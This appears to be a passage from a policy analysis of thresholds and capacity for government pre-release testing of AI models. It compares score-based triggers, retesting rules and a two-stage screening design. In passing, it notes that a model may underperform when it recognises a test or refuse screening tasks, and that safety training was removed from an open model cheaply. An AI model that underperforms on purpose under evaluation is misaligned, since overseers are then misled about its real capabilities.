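A rule based on the industry record would almost exempt open-weight models. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the closed frontier by an average of 8 ECI points and four months, according to Epoch AI. To beat the record by 5 points, a developer that far behind would have to gain 13 points in one release, which is almost a year of progress at the frontier. The same applies to Chinese developers, open or closed, because Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States.

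The fixed reference point covers all these models, but it has the same drawback as fixed levels, in that more models qualify as time passes. Of the 19 that qualify, 7 came out in the first five months of 2026 and 12 in the next two and a half months.

### Splitting one advance into several releases

A company could avoid a review by splitting an improvement across releases. If a new training method adds 6 points, the company could release a model with half the gain in March and one with the full gain in May. Neither model would qualify for review under the previous-record rule. Gains could also go unreviewed without anyone intending it, since ordinary competition raised the record by 18.6 points in small steps.

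The last-reviewed rule stops most of this, because the second release is 6 points above the last reviewed model. A company could still release a version 4.9 points above that model and sell it for months without review.

Updates under an existing name raise a similar problem, because rules such as the American AI Security Act depend on whether a modification is "substantial", and product names don't reliably show that. Anthropic released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and in Epoch's mid-2026 table the October version scores 4.3 points higher than the June version. That is slightly more than the frontier had risen in the 15 months from GPT-4 to the June version. GPT-5.1 got a new version number but scored slightly lower than GPT-5.

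Benchmark scores alone aren't enough to decide which models need testing. A developer may give a model new tools, remove a filter or publish the weights with little change in its scores. These changes affect what users can do with the model, so a sensible definition would list them separately and require the developer to report them whatever the score. For changes to the model itself, officials could set a threshold based on the gain in measured capability since the version they last tested.

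### One field can jump alone

A composite score can hide a jump in a single field, as with the hypothetical virology model described earlier. A developer that trained a model specifically for one dangerous skill could improve that skill much more than the model's overall ECI score, even though the ECI isn't a simple average.

A model's overall index score can also rise while its measured helpfulness in biology falls. Anthropic ran trials in which people with expertise wrote biological protocols with a model's help. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 improved the scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, with more critical errors, although Opus 4.6 scored 5.9 points higher on the ECI in the mid-2026 table. The drop may not be real,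 because the trials were small, had no published confidence intervals, and a model may underperform if it recognises a test, but the higher ECI score was still a poor guide to the trial results.

Small improvements also add up within a field. On a test of practical virology, the same paper gives approximate scores of 35 per cent for Opus 4, 38 for Opus 4.5 and 42 for Opus 4.6. Both upgrades would have fallen short of a threshold set at a 5-point rise over the previous model, although together they raised the score by about 7 points.

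### Rules that developers used for retesting

AI developers have used relative thresholds to decide when to repeat their own safety tests. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 set the threshold at a doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 set a goal of testing at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

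The multiples correspond to rough time intervals. If training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency improves threefold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. At that rate, it takes about 3.3 months to double, 6.7 months to grow fourfold and 8.7 months to grow sixfold. The time limits mattered because a company can greatly improve a model with little extra training compute, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

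Anthropic revised its rule in October 2024. It kept the fourfold figure but measured from the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, so small upgrades counted together. The revised rule also required a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated.

These companies have since moved away from the fixed multiples. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers new or updated models with a plausible chance of reaching one of its danger levels, including incremental updates with unexpectedly large gains. Google DeepMind relies on alert thresholds below its danger levels, and Anthropic's February 2026 policy relies on periodic risk reports. The newer rules are more flexible and focus more directly on danger. But outsiders can't easily check whether a company should have expected a large gain, whereas they could check whether it had tested after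 a fourfold increase in compute, at least if it disclosed how much it used.

Anterola and colleagues report that METR found 9 of 12 published safety policies specified how often to run tests. But Stelling and colleagues found that companies had made some of their commitments less specific or weaker without a clear reason. They point out that without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell a weakened rule from a sensible correction.

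### A break in the trend

Anterola and colleagues propose a relative threshold based on speed as a common trigger for responding to the danger that AI systems will greatly accelerate AI research. A government could also use it to choose models for review, though the researchers didn't design it for that purpose.

The calculation starts with a company's latest record-setting model and one of its earlier ones. The gain in ECI divided by the time between the two releases gives the company's current rate of progress:

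rate = (new score − old score) ÷ (new date − old date)

A model triggers review if the rate of improvement is at least five times the company's baseline over a period of at least three months. If the company releases models more often than every three months, evaluators compare the new model with the most recent model that is at least three months older. Splitting an advance into several releases therefore doesn't help the company avoid review.

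The factor of five comes from OpenAI's 2025 framework, which describes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's April 2026 policy instead refers to a doubling of the rate of progress, with AI contributions as a plausible cause. The two thresholds are similar. Three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth of progress, and a year at double speed produces 24 months' worth, so both gain 12 months over the normal pace.

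Claude Mythos Preview didn't cross the threshold, which required progress five times as fast as before. Anthropic scored it at 161 on its own version of the index, whose scores aren't comparable with Epoch's. Anterola and colleagues measured the improvement from Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and was 134 days older, because Opus 4.6 had come out only two months before Mythos Preview. Scores rose by about 43.6 points a year over that period, 2.66 times their baseline of 16.4 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to cross the threshold.

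Under the paper's threshold, the first model to complete AISI's simulated network attack would not have triggered a review. A threshold of twofold improvement would have triggered one, but it would also cause more false alarms.

On Epoch's scale, the same two older Claude models give a baseline of about 15 points a year. Five times that rate for three months comes to about 19 points, slightly more than the whole industry gained in the 16 months from o1 to GPT-5.5 Pro. The trigger would detect an extraordinary acceleration, which officials would want to know about, but it would almost never select an incremental model. A company whose models improved at a steady pace could release a dangerous one every two months for years without crossing the threshold.

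The baseline has to stay fixed, because if evaluators kept recalculating it from recent models, a steady acceleration would raise it along with the current rate, and they might never see a break. The threshold also depends on which period the baseline covers. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024. A threshold of five times the trend would be 30 points a year using the older trend of 6, and 70 using the newer trend of 14. Anterola and colleagues suggest a baseline period of either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone, and they accept that a trend fitted to one year is less precise.

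They also acknowledge that a company could slow its measured progress by delaying a release. With their Claude baseline, a gain of 21 points in three months is 5.1 times the normal rate, but holding the model back for three more months lowers that to 2.6 times. They would prefer to use the date a model becomes available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it, so outside auditors might have to check.

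The measure also covers only gains the company made before the new model existed, so any acceleration that the new model causes will appear only in its successors. A faster pace may come from more computing power instead of AI-assisted research. Anterola and colleagues reply that rapid progress could justify extra precautions whatever its cause, since other risks would rise with it.

### Repairs

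The most useful fix is to keep a cumulative count of improvement for each developer. Officials would compare every new model with the last one from the same company that they fully reviewed. With Epoch's mid-2026 scores, a 5-point rule and Claude 2 as the starting point, six Claude models would have qualified by June 2026: Claude 3 Opus, the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Fable 5. With one count for the whole industry, none of them would have. Separate counts require more reviews, because officials would review each company's model even when several companies reach the same level of capability.

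Even a cumulative count never covers a cheaper model that is weaker than its maker's last reviewed flagship, but a time limit can. Officials might review at least one model from each developer every six months, even if no score has risen. They would then see changes in safeguards and behaviour that the index doesn't measure. Officials should choose the model themselves, and sometimes pick a budget one, because a company could submit its safest product to restart the six-month period.

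Separate scores for hacking, biology and other dangerous fields would reveal a jump in one field that a composite score hides. Each field would need its own cumulative count, and more scores would mean more false alarms. If each of six independent tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly showing a jump, about one in four harmless models will trigger at least one of them. A quick retest in the field concerned would resolve many of these cases.

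## Combining thresholds, and how many models a government can test

Each of these fixes would require review of more models. Whether a government could test them all depends on how many testers it has, how long each model takes to test, and how many models arrive at once.

### Testers and budgets

The American and British institutes have worked at a similar pace. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two and a half years after its founding, or roughly 16 a year. The AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 leading models after its first two years, or about 15 a year. These totals don't measure how thorough the work was, because an evaluation might be a day of written questions or three weeks of attacks on a simulated network.

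Their budgets are much further apart. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. That is about eight times CAISI's budget according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), and almost six times according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The estimates apparently differ because Transformer includes half of a $10 million loan, which brings CAISI's funds for this year to about $15 million.

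AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Transformer says its workforce is over three times the size of CAISI's. That would give CAISI a few dozen people, though no official headcount is known. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists CAISI's duties, which include guidelines, industry standards and assessments of foreign AI as well as tests of American models.

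Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would raise the centre's budget to $20 million a year, but at a House hearing in July he said it needed closer to $100 million. In November its allocation was still $10 million. It also had no permanent director, and the administration was planning to move three of its senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. ABC News notes that some people expect closer ties with the president to bring the centre more money. Until that happens, the officials' departure would be a serious loss for such a small team.

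A government can also test a model and then make little use of the results. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's new model days before the June shutdown, but CAISI's findings apparently had little influence on the decision. The developers' published safety reports for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found but none that CAISI found.

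The NSA runs the classified cyber benchmark and would carry out the reviews under the American AI Security Act, but there are no public figures for how many people or how much money it assigns to AI models. NIST gives CAISSI the lead only on unclassified evaluations, so a larger budget for CAISSI wouldn't necessarily speed up the classified ones.

### How long a test takes

No government tester is known to have published start and finish dates for a test before release. The closest example is GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment 22 days later, on 8 July. The British and American institutes had at most 11 days for their preliminary look at Kimi K3, and METR had ten business days for five tasks on Opus 5.5. The 30 days in Trump's June order is therefore plausible for a full review, but nobody outside the agencies can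 tell whether it is enough.

The average number of reviews under way at once is the number of reviews per year, times the days each one takes, divided by 365. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about 7 times a year. A government that gave each new leader a 30-day review would have an average of 0.6 reviews under way at once (7 × 30 ÷ 365). With 40 such reviews a year, it would have 3.3.

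An agency needs more teams than it would to handle the average number of reviews under way at once, because releases bunch together. Even if release dates were random, an agency with 40 reviews a year would have five or more under way about 24 per cent of the time. With 7 a year, it would have two or more under way about 11 per cent of the time. Companies also launch within hours of each other, as Anthropic and OpenAI did on 22 September. If every review took the 60 days that the American AI Security Act would allow, the average number under way would double, to 6.6 for 40 reviews a year and 1.2 for 7.

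Reviewing every new leader is therefore manageable even for a small agency, if developers cooperate. Forty full reviews a year would be more than twice either institute's past pace. Splitting the work would leave each with 20, which is close to that pace. The two have an agreement to share research and testing, according to Transformer, and they tested Kimi K3 together. But after September's dispute over AISI's access, neither institute can rely on the other.

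### A two-stage design

A government can cover many more models if it gives most of them only a short test. It could organise this as follows.

1. The developer notifies the agency a few weeks before release. It names the earlier model that the new one builds on, lists changes to the safeguards, and says whether it will publish the weights.
2. Testers give the model a few hard tasks in each dangerous field, which takes about a day.
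3. If the model scores clearly below the trigger in every field, the developer can release it.
4. If the model reaches the trigger in any field, it gets a full review. So does a model that testers can't judge, for example because it refused half the tasks or seemed to recognise the test.
5. A model that would otherwise need a full review gets the short repeat test described earlier if the agency has already fully reviewed a close relative. Testers move on to a full review if anything looks odd.

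CAISSI already has some material for the screening stage. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale, through a partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry.

The trigger determines how many dangerous models the screen misses and how much work it creates. The table uses an invented set of 100 releases in one year, 10 of them dangerous. Each release gets a screening score from 0 to 100. Most of the dangerous models score high, but one scores 50 and another 30. In this example, every model that reaches the trigger gets a full 30-day review, and full reviews are always correct.

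| Score that triggers a full review | Full reviews | Dangerous models missed | Needless reviews | Reviews under way on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 18 | 2 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 40 | 39 | 1 | 30 | 3.2 |
| 0 (review everything) | 100 | 0 | 90 | 8.2 |

Lowering the trigger from 80 to 60 adds 11 reviews and catches three more dangerous models. Lowering it from 60 to 40 adds 21 reviews and catches one more. To catch the last dangerous model, officials would have to add 61 reviews. Whether that is worth the money depends on how much harm the model could do. It might well be worth it for a model that could help start a pandemic.

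But longer screens may find the last model with less work than more full reviews would. A dangerous model can score 30 because the testers gave it poor tools or too little computing time. AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Spending two or three days on each screen instead of one would take another 100 to 200 team-days a year, compared with 1,220 for 61 more full reviews at 20 working days each.

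The repeat test saves even more. If 20 of the 39 models that reach a trigger of 40 are close relatives of models the agency has already reviewed, they need only three days each. The year's work is then 100 days of screening, 60 days of repeat tests and 380 days of full reviews, or 540 team-days. Two and a half teams could do that, compared with about nine for full reviews of all 100 models. (This assumes that a team works 220 days a year.)

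Some of the seemingly needless reviews would still be useful. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. A review might show that a model can't help with a serious attack but also reveal a weakness in safeguards that the company has reused in a more capable product.

### Published combinations

Bommasani and colleagues' advice for California supports this kind of sequence, with compute as an easy first filter. They judge a metric partly by when officials can know it, how easy it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. For example, outsiders can try to repeat test results, but checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's computers. Bommasani and colleagues also want officials to be able to change a threshold's value or replace the metric entirely.

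They cite the EU's AI Act as an example of a combined approach, because the Commission can consider factors other than compute, such as whether a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Nobody knows a model's user numbers before launch, but for an incremental model, officials can look at the users of the version it will replace. If a million people will receive an upgrade on its first day, officials have good reason to check its safeguards, even if its scores have barely improved.

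Brundage and colleagues would audit a wide range of models, but at different depths. They would apply their lowest level of assurance to systems no more than a year behind the best, and aim for the second level at the companies closest to the frontier. A model behind the frontier would get a lighter audit instead of none. They also want an audit's findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Under that rule, an agency's approval of a model might lapse if the developer weakened a filter, even if the model hadn't changed.

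The one-year limit works well for near-copies of today's flagships. But because it is a relative rule, it would exclude cheap models with older dangerous skills, so a government would also need a fixed danger level.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) sort AI systems into three tiers based on capability, autonomy, field of use, and a combined assessment of purpose and demonstrated safety. Each system goes in the highest tier that any of these four indicates. Training compute can raise a system's tier but never lower it, so a developer can't escape scrutiny by training a dangerous model with little compute. Officials can provisionally move a system up a tier if its safeguards are unproven or easy to remove.

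The proposal covers who may use a system, not which systems governments should test. The public could download systems in the lowest tier, while only vetted organisations could use those in the highest. But officials could apply the same logic to testing by reviewing any model that a single indicator flags. That would suit incremental models, which often look ordinary on most measures but worrying on one.

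A rule that sends a model to review if it meets any one of several indicators misses few dangerous models but flags many harmless ones. For example, four indicators might each catch 70 per cent of dangerous models and flag 10 per cent of harmless ones, independently of each other. This rule would then catch 99 per cent of the dangerous models but also flag 34 per cent of the harmless ones. A rule that required a model to meet all four would flag almost no harmless models but catch only 24 per cent of the dangerous ones. In practice the indicators would overlap, so the two rules would differ less.

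People briefed on the American framework told Axios that a model must meet all three of its conditions, so it is closer to the second kind of rule. This keeps the workload low, but a dangerous model avoids review if it fails to meet even one condition, for example because it is open-weight.

### Four models, eight thresholds

The table applies these rules to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3, the open-weight successor to GLM-5.2. "Unclear" means that public data isn't enough to decide.

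| Threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Developer earns over $500 million a year from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
| OpenAI's High level for hacking | Yes | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Large rise over the industry's best model | Probably | Probably not | No | No |
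| Large rise over the developer's own best model | Probably | Probably not | No | Yes, in hacking |
| No more than a year behind the best | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| American framework, as reported | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Toh and Jain's top tier | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |

Every entry in the first row is unclear because none of the three companies is known to have published a compute figure for its model. A regulator with the power to demand the figures could fill in that row quickly. The entries for Luna are harder to fill in, because only tests of Luna can show how much of Astra's hacking skill it has kept.

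GLM-5.3's results vary the most from one threshold to another. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4 per cent for GLM-5.2. Mythos 5 scored 78 per cent, so a rule based on the industry's best model would not cover GLM-5.3, even though it more than doubled the score of Z.ai's previous model.

A threshold based on company size would probably miss GLM-5.3 too. CAISI (2026) reports that Z.ai's revenue had doubled every year since 2022 and reached $105 million in 2025. One more doubling would bring it to $210 million, still less than half the limit in the table. However, investors valued the company at $65 billion in July.

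Under the two-stage design, all four models would get at least a screen, and further testing would depend on what each government had already reviewed. AISI tested Astra before release, so it could give Luna a short repeat test. Opus 5.5's closest relatives are Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. AISI couldn't examine Mythos 5.1 before release, so it would need to give Opus 5.5 a full review unless it has since fully reviewed one of the two. American testers may have seen Mythos 5.1, in which case they could give Opus 5.5 a short review. GLM-5.3 would need a full review because its hacking score had risen so much, and testers would have to finish before Z.ai published the weights.

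### Models outside a government's reach

Nobody can correct a screening mistake once a model's weights are public, however well the thresholds are combined. Toh and Jain cite researchers who spent less than $200 on computing to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B. Officials could therefore set a lower trigger for open models. In the invented example, they might use 40 for open models and 60 for closed ones.

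Foreign developers may never submit their models, so CAISI has tested Chinese models after release, including ones well behind the frontier. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). Testing after release is too late to prevent misuse, but defenders get a warning and officials learn what attackers can already download, which they need to know to judge the marginal risk of the next model.

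Some Chinese companies do leave time for a test. Moonshot planned to wait 11 days between launching Kimi K3 and publishing its weights, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk. But CAISI took twice as long as Moonshot's 11 days to test GLM-5.2, and the developer decides how long to wait. Toh and Jain accept that some developers will publish powerful models whatever other countries want.

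American testing also depends on developers' consent. Transformer points out that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A developer that dislikes a wider rule can leave the scheme, so officials who ask for forty models a year may get to test fewer than if they had asked for ten.

A law could make testing compulsory without supplying enough testers. Four teams working without a break could complete about 48 reviews a year at 30 days each, but only about 24 at 60 days. If 40 models qualified and every review took the full 60 days, the missed-deadline rule in the American AI Security Act would let developers sell 16 of them before anyone had finished testing them.
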